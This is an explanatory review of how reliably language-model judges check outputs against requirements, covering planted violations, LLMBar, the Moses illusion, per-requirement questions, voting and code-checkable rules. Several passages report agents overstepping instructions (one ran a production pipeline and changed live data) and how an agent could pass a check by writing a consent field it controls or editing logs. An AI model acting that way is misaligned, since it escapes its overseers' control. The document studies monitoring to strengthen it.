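| The whole graph | Nearly perfect on trial reports and tables, but only back to the starting level on charts |

Models did better once someone had combined the facts for them, so finding the facts was not the main difficulty. The near-perfect scores with the whole graph are less impressive than they look, because the interpretations already state the correct conclusion and the model only has to notice that the planted claim contradicts it. The experiment also cannot distinguish a model that can't combine facts from one that can but doesn't.

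If the result carries over to the doctor's table, reminding the judge that the patients' own doctors prescribed the drug might not help much. It would probably help more to point out that study C therefore did not assign patients at random.

Liu and colleagues also had another model score, from 0 to 100, how thoroughly the models' written reasoning on trial reports checked the claim. On planted violations, Gemini 3.0 Flash's reasoning averaged 91.4 when it correctly rejected the claim and 65.1 when it wrongly accepted it. This fits the idea that Gemini stopped checking too early. However, two of the four scoring criteria give credit for the verdict as well as the checking, so correct rejections would score higher anyway. The scores also correlated only moderately (0.47) with a person's.

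### Stricter prompts and the trade-off curve

One possible remedy is to tell the judge to check everything, which Liu and colleagues tried with Gemini 3.0 Flash. A lenient prompt told it not to reject a claim merely because evidence was missing. A strict prompt told it to accept a claim only if the evidence explicitly supported every part. Two more prompts, one lenient and one strict, also told it to split the claim into parts and check each one before giving its verdict.

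For each prompt, they plotted the share of true claims accepted against the share of false claims accepted. The points lay along one smooth curve, with the ordinary prompt between the lenient and strict ones. Stricter prompts made Gemini reject more planted violations, but also more true claims. Even with the strictest prompt, which made it list the parts, Gemini was less accurate on planted violations than it had been on ordinary ones. All these prompts asked for one overall verdict rather than a separate ruling on each requirement.

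Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the ordinary prompt, lay on the same curve. On charts, replacing Gemini 3.0 Flash with Sonnet would cut the false accept rate on planted violations from 39.4% to 16.9%, but raise the false reject rate by about as much, from 24.4% to 47.4%. The two models' balanced accuracy, calculated from true claims and planted violations, is within two points on all three datasets. So Sonnet's better record on planted violations seems to come mostly from caution. Liu and colleagues attribute the caution to safety training, but they did not test that.

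Not every model is on that curve, though. GPT-4o-mini did worse than Gemini 3.0 Flash on both true claims and planted violations in all three datasets, and GPT-5-mini did better than Gemini 3.0 Flash on both for charts. A better judge can therefore reduce both kinds of error, even if a stricter prompt only reduces one by increasing the other.

A judge can also reject an output for the wrong reason. In a side experiment, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check its own solutions to 198 very hard science questions. It rejected 75 of its wrong solutions but identified the mistake in only 19 of them. With the strict prompt, it rejected 88 and identified the mistake in 24. Anyone running a planted-violation test should therefore ask the judge for its reason and count separately the rejections in which it identifies the planted fault.

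### The explanation from training data

Liu and colleagues suggest that the habit comes from training. In scientific writing, the evidence usually supports the claims, and a reader can usually confirm a claim from something stated directly. A model trained on such text would rarely be shown a claim whose main statement is right but whose details are wrong, so training would do little to teach it to check the details. They add that most training tasks reward a model for finding some supporting evidence, not for confirming every part of a claim.

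This is plausible, but they offer it as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is thin. They did not count how often such claims appear in training data or compare models trained on different data. The closest they came to a test was to train Qwen3-8B, a small model, on examples that required combining facts. They tried both training it to imitate worked examples and rewarding it for correct verdicts. If a lack of examples were the whole problem, this training should have helped the model tell good claims from bad ones. Instead, the model became more likely to reject claims in general. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, but it does not rule the hypothesis out, because they trained only one small model and the extra training was brief compared with the original training.

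### LLMBar, an earlier test with tempting wrong answers

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of responses that tests judges on attractive wrong answers. In each pair, one response follows the instruction and the other does not, and the judge must pick the one that does. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and guessing scores 50%.

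In 134 of the pairs, the worse response is a good answer to a similar instruction that asks for something different. Zeng and colleagues found each similar instruction by searching the collection that the original came from. A weak model wrote the correct response, and a stronger model or a person wrote the wrong one, so the wrong one tended to be better written. For example, one instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The correct response is just "96", while the wrong one explains how to calculate the surface area of any cube and gives the formula 6s². The wrong response is on topic, true and more informative, but it doesn't give the number the instruction asked for.

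Zeng and colleagues then dropped any pair that most of eight verdicts from ChatGPT-based judges got right, and checked the rest by hand. They built 319 hard pairs in this and similar ways, and a further 100 pairs from existing collections of ordinary responses. On a sample of 60 hard pairs, two people who had not helped to build the set agreed with each other 95% of the time. These are some of the results:

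| Judge | Ordinary pairs | Neighbouring-instruction pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 93.5% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4, told to put following the instruction first | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4, also given its own checklist and its own answer | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| ChatGPT, plain prompt | 79.0% | 17.9% |
| A reward model trained on human ratings | 70.0% | 38.1% |

ChatGPT's 17.9% is unfairly low because the filtering had removed pairs that ChatGPT got right. The test was fairer for the reward model, a program that scores outputs during training, but the reward model still scored the wrong response higher most of the time. A model trained on such scores would learn to write answers that look good but address a slightly different question.

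Better prompts helped here, and the gain did not come merely from trading one kind of error for another, because a judge that must choose between two responses cannot raise its score by rejecting more of them. Telling the judge to put instruction-following first also did no harm on the ordinary pairs. One likely reason the result differs from that for the scientific claims is that GPT-4 could easily see that a formula is not a number, once the prompt specified that this mattered more than polish. Checking the planted scientific claims often required an inference that the model could not make reliably. If so, a better prompt will help more when a judge prioritizes the wrong criteria than when the check itself is hard.

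GPT-4 did much worse on another 89 pairs. Each instruction in this set had an added requirement about wording that a few lines of code could check, such as "exactly 23 words" or "not containing the word 'them'". The instruction made this requirement the first priority, and only the less polished response met it. Across five prompts, GPT-4 chose correctly between 40.4% and 55.6% of the time, which is close to guessing.

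Newer judges still make many errors on the hard pairs, at least when the judges are small. *VERA* (2026), a method for periodically updating a judge, raised average accuracy on the four groups of hard pairs from 59.6% to 65.0% for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 57.1% to 70.2% for one with 14 billion. GPT-4 averaged 73.1% on the same groups in 2023 with a plain prompt. These scores don't cover today's largest models, which would probably do much better. Researchers still use the hard pairs as a benchmark. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) ran thirteen models on them to validate a new way of measuring judges.

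### The Moses illusion

People make a similar mistake. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, even though they know that Noah built the Ark. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reviews the research on this. Erickson and Mattson (1981) warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable, but they still answered 52.3% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong. That figure covers only people who knew the right name, but it comes from only four questions. When participants had to judge statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" as true or false, they missed the error 26.5% of the time. When Nixon replaced Moses, people no longer missed the error. Moses, like study C in the doctor's table, goes unnoticed because he is closely related to the right answer.

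*Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) summarises several explanations that Reder and Kusbit (1991) tested. One is that people notice the wrong name and politely ignore it. Reder and Kusbit told some participants to answer "can't say" to distorted questions, and told others to overlook the distortion and answer the intended question. If people were noticing the error and choosing to ignore it, reporting it should have been easier than overlooking it. Reporting was slower and produced more mistakes. In the first four experiments, participants told to report distortions missed 32% to 35% of them.

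People did not skip over the wrong name either. Reder and Kusbit timed their reading word by word and found that, if anything, people spent longer on the name when they missed the error. Reading the relevant facts beforehand made people faster and better informed but not reliably better at spotting distortions. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002), a thesis that tabulates twenty years of these experiments, gives illusion rates of 31% with such preparation and 35% without it. This resembles the finding that isolated observations did not consistently help language models. Reder and Kusbit concluded that people compare a question with memory only roughly and accept a close enough match.

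Carelessness does not seem to explain the illusion either. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted. Every question offered "can't say" as an option, but the students fell for 49% of the distorted ones. In later experiments, paying people for correct answers reduced the illusion only slightly.

People also show the trade-off that appeared with stricter prompts. Kamas and colleagues had people study sentences such as "NOAH took two animals of each kind into the ark" before answering questions. They missed 24% of the distortions when the name was in capitals and 33% when the answer, "TWO", was. But capitalizing the name did not make them measurably better at telling distorted questions from normal ones, and the analysis suggested that it just made them readier to call a question distorted. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*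 reports a similar trade-off. A hard-to-read font led people to fall for fewer distorted questions, but also to answer fewer normal ones correctly.

One method that Kamas and colleagues tried did improve detection without this drawback. Just before the distorted question, they asked another that brought out something distinctive about the wrong name, such as "What sea did Moses part?" People then missed 30% of the distortions, compared with 42% after an unrelated question. The equivalent for the doctor's table would be to ask the judge how the patients in each study came to receive the drug before asking for a verdict. This resembles having the judge produce its own answer first. It would need testing on language models.

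People may at least have some sense that something is wrong. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, found that people who fell for the illusion were less confident than when they answered normal questions, even when they had to respond quickly while doing another task. One could therefore recheck a person's hesitant verdicts. This would not have worked with Gemma in the search experiments, because its confidence was just as high when it was wrong.

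People and language models may make this mistake for different reasons, but the human errors still matter for the fifth step of building a test set, in which people confirm the planted violations. Someone who only checks whether the doctor's table looks right may miss study C, just as a judge might. Someone who already knows where the fault is, like the checker of the scientific claims, may agree too readily that it is a fault. It is better to ask a specific question, such as "How did the patients in study C come to receive the drug?", without revealing the expected answer.

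## Judging each requirement separately

The question of how patients in study C came to receive the drug concerns only one requirement, the study's type. Someone building an overseer can write such a question for every requirement in the specification, have the judge answer yes or no to each, and accept the output only if every answer is yes. The study's size and date should then not affect the verdict on its type.

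### Turning a specification into questions

The doctor's six requirements become these questions:

| Requirement | Question for the judge | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Is the output a table? | The output |
| Subject | Is the table about the named drug? | The output |
| Count | Does it have exactly three entries? | The output |
| Type | In every study, did chance decide which treatment each patient got? | The last column, or each study's own report |
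| Date | Did every study appear in 2020 or later? | The second column, or each study's own report |
| Sample size | Does every row give a number of participants? | The third column |

The last three questions each cover three rows, so a cautious builder could ask them row by row, for twelve questions in all. Wording the type question as "Is every study good evidence about the drug?" would let the overseer judge relevance again, which a question about chance avoids.

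Not every requirement can be judged this way. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built a test set for judges called RuVerBench out of requirements that people had written for other benchmarks. They removed about 6% as ambiguous or unverifiable. Their filters suggest three conditions for a usable requirement:

- It contains one condition. "Three recent randomised trials" contains several, and a judge could confirm one of them and answer yes.
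- The judge has the evidence. A judge that sees only the table can check what the table says about study C, but not what the researchers really did.
- Any comparison has a fixed reference. Nobody can check "the most up-to-date trials" without a source or a cut-off date, whereas "2020 or later" is settled.

Peng and colleagues also addressed association-based verification in their instructions to human annotators. Annotators had to answer no when an output discussed a related topic but left out a required qualifier, number or step. They also had to find positive evidence that the requirement was met, rather than infer it from the absence of an obvious violation. Both rules would also suit a judge's prompt.

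Splitting is harder when one requirement depends on another. For example, whether the doctor's table has three entries depends on whether study C counts as one, so the builder has to settle that in the wording of the question. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on several kinds of instruction, and most scored lowest on those with conditional branches and sequences of steps, at least on one of the two measures.

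In *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM*, Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) split real users' requests into lists of requirements and compared ways of checking them. They scored judges with F1, which combines the share of a judge's rejections that are right with the share of violations it catches. GPT-4-Turbo's F1 on violations was 48.5% when it reasoned about a whole list at once and 65.5% when it reasoned about each requirement in a separate call, which roughly doubled the cost.

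### Combining the answers

Six correct answers do not help if the overseer then averages them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, describe how training pipelines commonly turn a judge's verdicts into a reward. With wₖ for the weight of requirement k, and all weights positive,

reward = sum of wₖ over the requirements met ÷ sum of all wₖ.

With equal weights, the doctor's table scores 5/6, or 0.83, even if the judge correctly answers no to the type question. Partial credit may be reasonable in training, where it rewards a model for getting closer, but it is a poor way to decide whether a doctor should rely on the table. An overseer that accepts or rejects outputs should reject any output that fails even one mandatory requirement.

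Asking for a rating instead of a yes or no leaves room for a similar mistake. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that had been told only to fix a bug and write tests, but also ran a full production pipeline and changed live data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but rated its severity 2 out of 10, partly because the fix was correct and the pipeline had finished without errors. The reference score was 8. Severity ratings are sensible for Apollo Research's intended use, which is finding the worst of thousands of records to read first, but they don't measure whether the agent stayed within its instructions.

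Ratings did not consistently make judges more accurate either. When Zhang, Li and colleagues had judges rate each requirement from 0 to 10 instead of answering yes or no, the larger of their two judges became less accurate in all four settings, and the smaller one improved in three. The reference answers came from a majority vote of three stronger models, so accuracy here means agreement with those models. Training with ratings still produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, probably because ratings separated responses that would have tied under yes-or-no judgments.

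### How reliable the individual verdicts are

RuVerBench has 2,458 cases, each pairing one output with one requirement and a human label. Some of the outputs are long research reports, and the rest are complete records of coding agents at work. Peng and colleagues tested 18 judges and scored them by balanced accuracy, averaged over four categories of requirement in each domain.

| | Research reports | Coding-agent records |
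|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,615 | 843 |
| Average length of output, in tokens (word fragments) | 7,100 | 49,400 |
| Share of cases that break the requirement | 61% | 17% |
| Best judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 94.7 | GPT-5.4, 89.4 |
| Human reference | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judges therefore come close to the human scores, although the comparison slightly favours the humans. Two groups labelled every case independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. Peng and colleagues rechecked only the disagreements, so any mistake both groups made was recorded as the correct answer. The human score for coding is also an average of two quite different figures, 94.8 for the hired annotators and 86.2 for the internal group, and GPT-5.4 scored between them.

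A high overall score can hide a weak category. On research reports, GPT-5.4 scored 95.1 on format requirements and 86.4 on reasoning requirements. On coding records, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8 on planning but only 72.1 on tool use, where a judge may have to inspect many actions before answering. These models are from the first half of 2026, and newer ones would probably do better. But the filtering had removed the ambiguous requirements, which a real specification is likely to contain.

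### Partial satisfaction and invented requirements

Peng and colleagues read through the mistakes of leading models and found two main kinds. The first is accepting work that meets only part of a requirement. One requirement was that a table's row on a particular study include the study's title, a statistical test and a point about industry diversification. The row gave the market, the period and the main conclusion, and Qwen3.5-27B accepted it. In another case, every piece of information had to fall within 2019 to 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the report because its stated time frame was right, and missed the older evidence in it.

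Both mistakes are forms of association-based verification. Judging a requirement separately removes the influence of the other requirements, but a judge can still look for something related to that requirement without checking whether the requirement is met.

In a real case, condensed here, an agent had a hidden instruction never to reveal secrets from a certain file, and never to mention that rule to the user. The user asked it to open the file and paste in a payment key. The agent refused, explaining that the workspace had a strict rule against exposing secrets. A judge was asked whether the agent had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge answered yes, because the agent had refused to reveal the secrets. The refusal was right, but the explanation disclosed the hidden rule. The judge had answered a related question, whether the agent had protected the secrets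 in the file.

Judges also replaced a stated rule with a more familiar one. One requirement was that all text shown to the user be in Chinese. The agent wrote in English, and DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted this because the user had written in English. Matching the user's language is usually polite, but here it violated the requirement.

The second kind of mistake is inventing requirements, which leads to false rejects. One requirement was about GitHub's filters for code that matches public code. The answer described the filters, but Claude Opus 4.7 rejected it for not explicitly calling them a necessary safeguard, although that phrase was not required.

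The same model can be strict when judging one kind of work and lenient when judging another. On coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as compulsory, while Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 often accepted near-matches, while Opus was strict. A team therefore cannot safely choose a judge for one domain based on how strict it was in another.

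### Strict prompts

Peng and colleagues then tried several ways of improving six of the judges. They used a fifth of the cases, which makes the results less reliable. A fifth of the coding cases is about 170, and only around 30 of those would break their requirement. Since the score averages four categories, a few verdicts can move it by several points.

A strict prompt told the judge to answer yes only if the output met the requirement explicitly and completely. On coding records, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered the score of Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six judges, by 9.2. On research reports, the changes ranged from a 4.0-point loss to a 1.0-point gain. A flexible prompt, which told the judge to accept equivalent wording, lowered the scores of five of the six judges on coding records.

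A strict prompt plausibly helps a judge that accepts too much and harms one that already invents requirements. This would fit the trade-off between false accepts and false rejects that appeared with scientific claims. Telling a judge to be strict does not tell it which details the requirement includes.

### Several requirements in one call

Because separate calls take time and money, many systems use batching, which gives the judge several requirements at once and asks for a verdict on each. Batching brings back some of the risk that splitting was meant to remove. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) points to the halo effect in human ratings, where a good impression of one quality raises the scores for others. A judge that has just confirmed the drug, the date and the sample size may be more likely to confirm the type.

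In RuVerBench, batching two to four requirements per call changed scores on research reports by −6.5 to +2.3 points. On coding records, Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points with two requirements per call. With four or five, every judge scored lower, and GLM-5.1 lost 35.4 points at five. GLM-5.1 had scored 80.8 on the full set of coding records, so a fall that large would leave it near or below chance. Divided attention alone seems unlikely to cause such a drop. Some judges may have attached verdicts to the wrong requirements or returned badly formatted replies, which the scoring replaced with random labels.

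Pan and colleagues found a smaller but still large cost with ordinary chat responses:

| Judge | Whole list, no reasoning | Whole list, with reasoning | One at a time, no reasoning | One at a time, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61.0 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.4 | 70.4 | 75.5 | 82.2 |

The figures are balanced accuracy. The way Pan and colleagues chose their cases probably exaggerates the advantage of separate calls. They first had four models judge whole lists and threw out every requirement on which all four agreed, so the remaining cases were ones where whole-list judging had already proved unreliable. Many of the "correct" labels came from models judging the requirements one by one.

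A separate comparison does not rely on those labels. Three judges graded the same set of responses. When they judged whole lists without reasoning, the share of requirements they counted as met ranged from 55% to 80%. When they judged each requirement in a separate call, with reasoning, the range narrowed to 62% to 74%. The original 25-point spread means at least one judge was badly wrong, though closer agreement does not prove that the judges were right.

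For short outputs, judging requirements in small batches may be an acceptable way to save money once a team has tested it on its own material. For long agent records, the evidence favours one requirement per call. Rao and Callison-Burch note that separate calls multiply the number of requests by the number of requirements but raise the cost far less.

### Repeated votes

A judge may answer the same question differently on different runs, so another remedy is to ask it several times and take the majority verdict. Suppose that the judge gives the right answer to a particular question with probability p on each run, and that the runs are independent. With an odd number of votes k, the majority is right with probability

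P = Σ C(k, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than k/2,

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the k votes are right. If p is 0.8, five votes raise the chance of a right answer to 94%. If p is 0.3, five votes lower it to 16%. Voting makes a judge more consistent, which helps only on questions that it tends to get right.

Voting helped GPT-OSS-120B on some requirements and hurt it on others. On about 80% of the coding requirements, it was right more often than not, and voting made it nearly perfect. On the other 20%, a single vote was right 10.5% of the time, and a majority of five was right only 4.4% of the time. Its overall score rose by 0.6 points with three votes and then fell, ending 3.6 points down with nine. The other judges gained up to 4.5 points on coding records and little more than one point on research reports. Most of the gain came from the first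 three to five votes.

A judge that wrongly accepts study C because it concerns the right drug will probably make the same mistake if asked again. A vote among different models might work better. Apollo Research had 16 models score the severity of failures planted in coding sessions, and found that averaging scores from different models consistently beat averaging repeated runs of one. Averaging repeated runs reduces random variation but not the model's bias, while different models' biases may partly offset each other. The best combinations always included models from different developers, because models from the same developer often made similar errors. Here too, the reference scores came from other language models.

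It is less clear how much different models' errors overlap. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of their three leading judges overlapped by 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records, which they call surprisingly low. If overlap means the share of the judges' combined errors that they had in common, these judges still shared more mistakes than chance would produce, since two judges that each erred independently on 8% of cases would overlap by only about 4%.

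Rao and Callison-Burch found a stronger connection when they compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. On Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, whereas about 50% would have matched if their errors had been independent. Many of these verdicts were ratings rather than yes-or-no answers, and noisy human labels may account for some of the shared "errors". Even so, three models agreeing that the doctor's table contains only randomised trials should count for much less than three independent opinions.

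### When nearly every answer should be yes

Most outputs meet most of their requirements, which makes a judge's accuracy easy to misread. For *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) had people label 653 requirements across 141 responses to instructions. Of these requirements, 555 were labelled as met, 65 as broken and 33 as partly met. One instruction asked for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". The response was "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." It meets two of the three requirements but breaks the one about the letter.

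A judge that answered yes every time would be right on 555 of the 653 requirements, or 85%. Lee, Koh and colleagues tested seven models, some both with and without reasoning, for a total of eleven judges. Only three beat 85%, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 85.8%. This may be partly because each judge received the whole list of requirements in one call.

The judges were still more useful than one that always says yes, because they caught some violations. Lee, Koh and colleagues measured this by calculating F1 separately for "yes", "no" and "partial" and averaging the three. Always answering yes would score about 0.31, and the judges scored between 0.44 and 0.64. Ranking the judges by this score gave a different order from ranking them by accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, while the small Qwen3.5-4B scored only 0.53 despite being more accurate (85.3% compared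 with 82.8%).

Within these averages, the representative judges were good at recognising met requirements, worse at recognising broken ones, and worst by far at recognising partly met ones. Most judges labelled a partly met requirement "yes" more often than "partial". A table in which two of three studies are randomised trials would partly meet the doctor's requirement. An overseer that only accepts or rejects should count such cases as violations, and its builder should report the false accept rate on them separately.

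A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning changed its verdict on only 2.9% of requirements over five runs, the lowest rate of all. But it was right on 82.2% of the requirements, which is lower than the accuracy of a judge that always answers yes.

### Why another test found the opposite

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *SEQUOR*, which tests whether assistants keep following instructions through long conversations. A judge decides whether each reply complies. To choose the judge, the researchers paired 500 requirements with 500 tasks. For each pair, two models each wrote one answer meant to meet the requirement and one meant to break it. The four candidate judges accepted only 0.7% to 1.7% of the answers meant as violations, but rejected 8.9% to 15.1% of those meant to comply.

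Part of the difference arises because F1 falls when a class is rare. GPT-OSS-120B, the judge that Canaverde and colleagues chose, rejected 98.8% of the violations and 11.5% of the compliant answers. At the same rates, it would catch about 64 of the 65 broken requirements in MCJudgeBench and wrongly reject about 64 of the 555 met ones. Its F1 would then be about 0.67 for "no" and 0.94 for "yes". Rarity cannot explain all of the difference, because most judges in MCJudgeBench also correctly identified a smaller share of the broken requirements than of the met ones, and those shares do not depend on how rare each class is.

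The violations themselves probably account for much of the rest. A model told to break a rule is likely to break it thoroughly. If the rule is to write entirely in capitals, it might write an ordinary paragraph in lower case, whereas a model trying to comply might slip on one word. The one-word slip is harder to see, and an overseer will usually encounter violations of that kind. Pan and colleagues used models' ordinary mistakes in their test because artificial failures may not carry over to real use.

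Some of the answers meant to comply may not have done so, because a model can try to follow a rule and fail, and Canaverde and colleagues checked only some of the answers by hand. When a judge correctly rejected a failed attempt, the test would have counted that as a false reject. So the test may understate how hard violations are to detect and overstate how often judges reject good work.

The choice of requirements further limits how widely the result applies. Canaverde and colleagues kept only those on which three models usually agreed, and those models were also three of the four candidate judges. All the requirements concerned language, style, format or number rather than content, so one such as "Every study must be a randomised trial" would not have been included.

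Planted violations are still useful if they resemble real mistakes, as the one in the doctor's table does. A team could use edits like that one to test particular requirements, and hand-label a sample of real outputs to see which mistakes its system makes.

### What splitting does to good outputs

Every extra question gives the judge another chance to reject a good output. If the judge wrongly answers no to a share r of questions whose answer should be yes, and its errors are independent, a compliant output with n requirements fails with probability

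1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

With six requirements and a 3% false reject rate on each, the judge would reject 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17%, of compliant tables, which is about 134 of the hospital's 800. Asking the twelve row-by-row questions would raise this to 31% if each question had the same error rate, though narrower questions should be easier. To keep the total at 5%, the false reject rate on each of the six requirements could be no higher than about 0.85%.

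The errors may not be independent. If the judge makes all its mistakes on the same few confusing tables, as few as 3% of compliant tables might fail, but if it never makes two mistakes on the same table, 18% will. A team can measure the actual failure rate by running the whole list on outputs it knows to be good and counting how many fail.

Error rates in published tests are often higher than 3%. At GPT-OSS-120B's rate of 11.5%, a judge would wrongly fail a reply that met three requirements 31% of the time if its errors were independent. SEQUOR counts a reply as successful only if it meets every requirement in force at that point, so its judge may make assistants look worse at following several instructions than they are. Some of that 11.5% probably comes from faulty answers rather than faulty judging, as explained above.

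Splitting also gives less protection against false accepts than the number of questions suggests. The doctor's table breaks one requirement, so the judge can correctly reject it only on the question about type. If the judge misses that kind of violation 40% of the time, it will accept about 34% of such tables. The figure is below 40% only because the judge rejects some tables for other, mistaken reasons.

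Giving the judge fewer questions reduces false rejects. If a program checked four of the six requirements without error and the judge checked only the other two, the judge would wrongly reject about 6% of compliant tables instead of 17%.

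## Deciding which requirements code can settle

Someone has to decide which of the judge's questions a program can answer before it takes over any of them. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check the deadline from two timestamps, but deciding whether a conflict is material, meaning serious enough to matter, takes judgement.

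A programmer could still write a check for materiality, but since no field records it, the program would have to test for something detectable, such as a mention of a conflict. This would be association-based verification in code, because the program would pass every disclosure that mentions a conflict, even if it describes a trivial conflict and leaves out the serious one.

### Codable and judgement requirements

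A requirement is codable if a fixed procedure, applied to explicitly stated facts, gives the exact answer without anyone interpreting words, weighing degrees or making a value judgement. Any other requirement is a judgement requirement. The distinction does not depend on how hard the requirement is to check. Counting the words in a long report is tedious but codable. Rudeness in a letter requires judgement because no fixed procedure detects it, even though anyone can see it.

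If code is used to check a requirement that needs judgement, the overseer certifies something that nobody assessed, and the verdict looks like any other. Sending a judge a requirement that code could check wastes a model call, according to Rhodes.

The second error can also reduce accuracy, because judges are unreliable at some things that code does exactly. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four models repeatedly judge whether the same texts met requirements such as a 200-word limit. Their verdicts agreed across runs more than 99% of the time on average. But the word count that a judge cited most often for a text appeared in only about 19% of its runs. A judge that miscounts can still reach the right verdict if the text is well under the limit, but not reliably if it is close. Shergadwala recommends using code to check everything that it can verify exactly.

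Code may be able to settle most of a specification. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) hand-sorted 126 requirements for customer-service agents, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. They judged that code could enforce 93 of them, or 74%, mostly with simple checks such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the person cancelling it. The share ranged from 60% for the medical assistant, whose requirements a language model had written, to 94% for the in-car assistant. The other 33 requirements concerned tone, unsupported statements, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense.

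One airline requirement prohibited offering compensation unless the user "explicitly asks for it". Hong and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead block the compensation tools until the user's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". A customer who wrote "I want my hotel bill paid" would then get nothing. That may be acceptable if the developer chooses it knowingly and records that the code enforces a different rule. But if the developer mistakes the original requirement for one that code can settle, the code may enforce a different rule without anyone noticing.

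Meeting the requirements that code can check is weak evidence of meeting the others. Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, tested a dummy system that answered every request with "AAA" on IFEval, a test whose requirements can all be checked by code. The dummy system scored 17.55, not far below the 19.72 of GPT-2, an early language model. For diagrams written in code, they recommend using a parser to check the syntax and a judge to check the logic.

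### Asking models to sort the requirements

A person can sort the requirements in a short specification by hand, but Rhodes is concerned with agents in fields such as finance and healthcare, where regulators write the rules and there may be thousands of them. The obvious solution is to ask a model which requirements code can settle.

Rhodes tested this with 832 requirements and four models: Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. Two hundred were clear cases, 231 came from the EU AI Act and guidance from FINRA, a US financial regulator, 73 came from the rules of a working credit agent, and 328 were synthetic. Rhodes measured agreement between pairs of models with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.92 to 0.99 on the clear cases but only 0.20 to 0.50 on the regulatory text.

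The models also erred in different directions. Some of the percentages below follow from Rhodes's other figures.

| Model | Regulatory text: judgement requirements called codable | Regulatory text: codable requirements called judgement | Agent rules: judgement requirements called codable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
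| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |

GPT-4o was the most cautious model on regulatory text but the least cautious on the agent's rules. A team that chose it for the agent's rules because of its caution on regulatory text would have chosen badly. The last column covers only 24 requirements, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but all four models moved in the same direction.

Rhodes's explanation is that agent rules look mechanical because they name fields. One rule forbids the agent from setting `customer_consent_logged` to true without the customer's explicit consent. The name looks like a database column, so checking the rule looks like a lookup. But the agent writes that field, so reading it would show only that the agent recorded consent, which is not evidence that the customer gave it. The explanation is plausible, although comparing whole sets of rules does not isolate the effect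 of field names.

More detailed instructions made the models agree more often but did not make them reliable. Given a decision procedure and eight worked examples, they disagreed on 34% of EU AI Act requirements, down from 65%. Across the regulatory text, the models went from disagreeing to unanimous on 71 requirements, and their answer was right for 57.7% of them. Calling all 71 codable would have been right for 74.6%. With eight different but equally correct examples, the models became unanimous on a partly different set of requirements and were right on 75.9% of those.

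### Testing the check itself

Rhodes's alternative is to use the models' opinions only to nominate requirements, and then to test the code. The procedure, called COVER, works like this:

1. Several models sort each requirement independently. Those that all of them call codable go first.
2. The system writes a check for the requirement, consisting of a list of facts to read from the record and a rule for combining them. A model extracts the facts and code applies the rule.
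3. It rejects any check that merely hands the question back, such as one whose only fact is "the conflict is material".
4. It tests whether the facts come from fields that the agent cannot write, such as a server's timestamps.
5. It changes the value of a fact to see whether the verdict can change. If no change makes a difference, the check is not testing anything.
6. It rewords the record using fixed templates and tests whether the verdict stays the same.

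A requirement goes to a judge if its check fails any of these tests, crashes, or needs a field that is missing. The three-day deadline should pass the tests because its check reads two timestamps, and the verdict changes when one of them moves by a week but not when the accompanying note is reworded. The consent rule fails at step 4, so it goes to a judge.

The restriction on fields makes sense whatever the rest of the procedure achieves. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) applies it to a program that approves or blocks an agent's actions. The program takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent cannot get a transfer through by stating that the user approved it. But suitable fields may be hard to find. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of systems that record what agents do, found that the published descriptions did not establish protection against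 tampering. The agent's operator could edit, shorten or reorder the logs.

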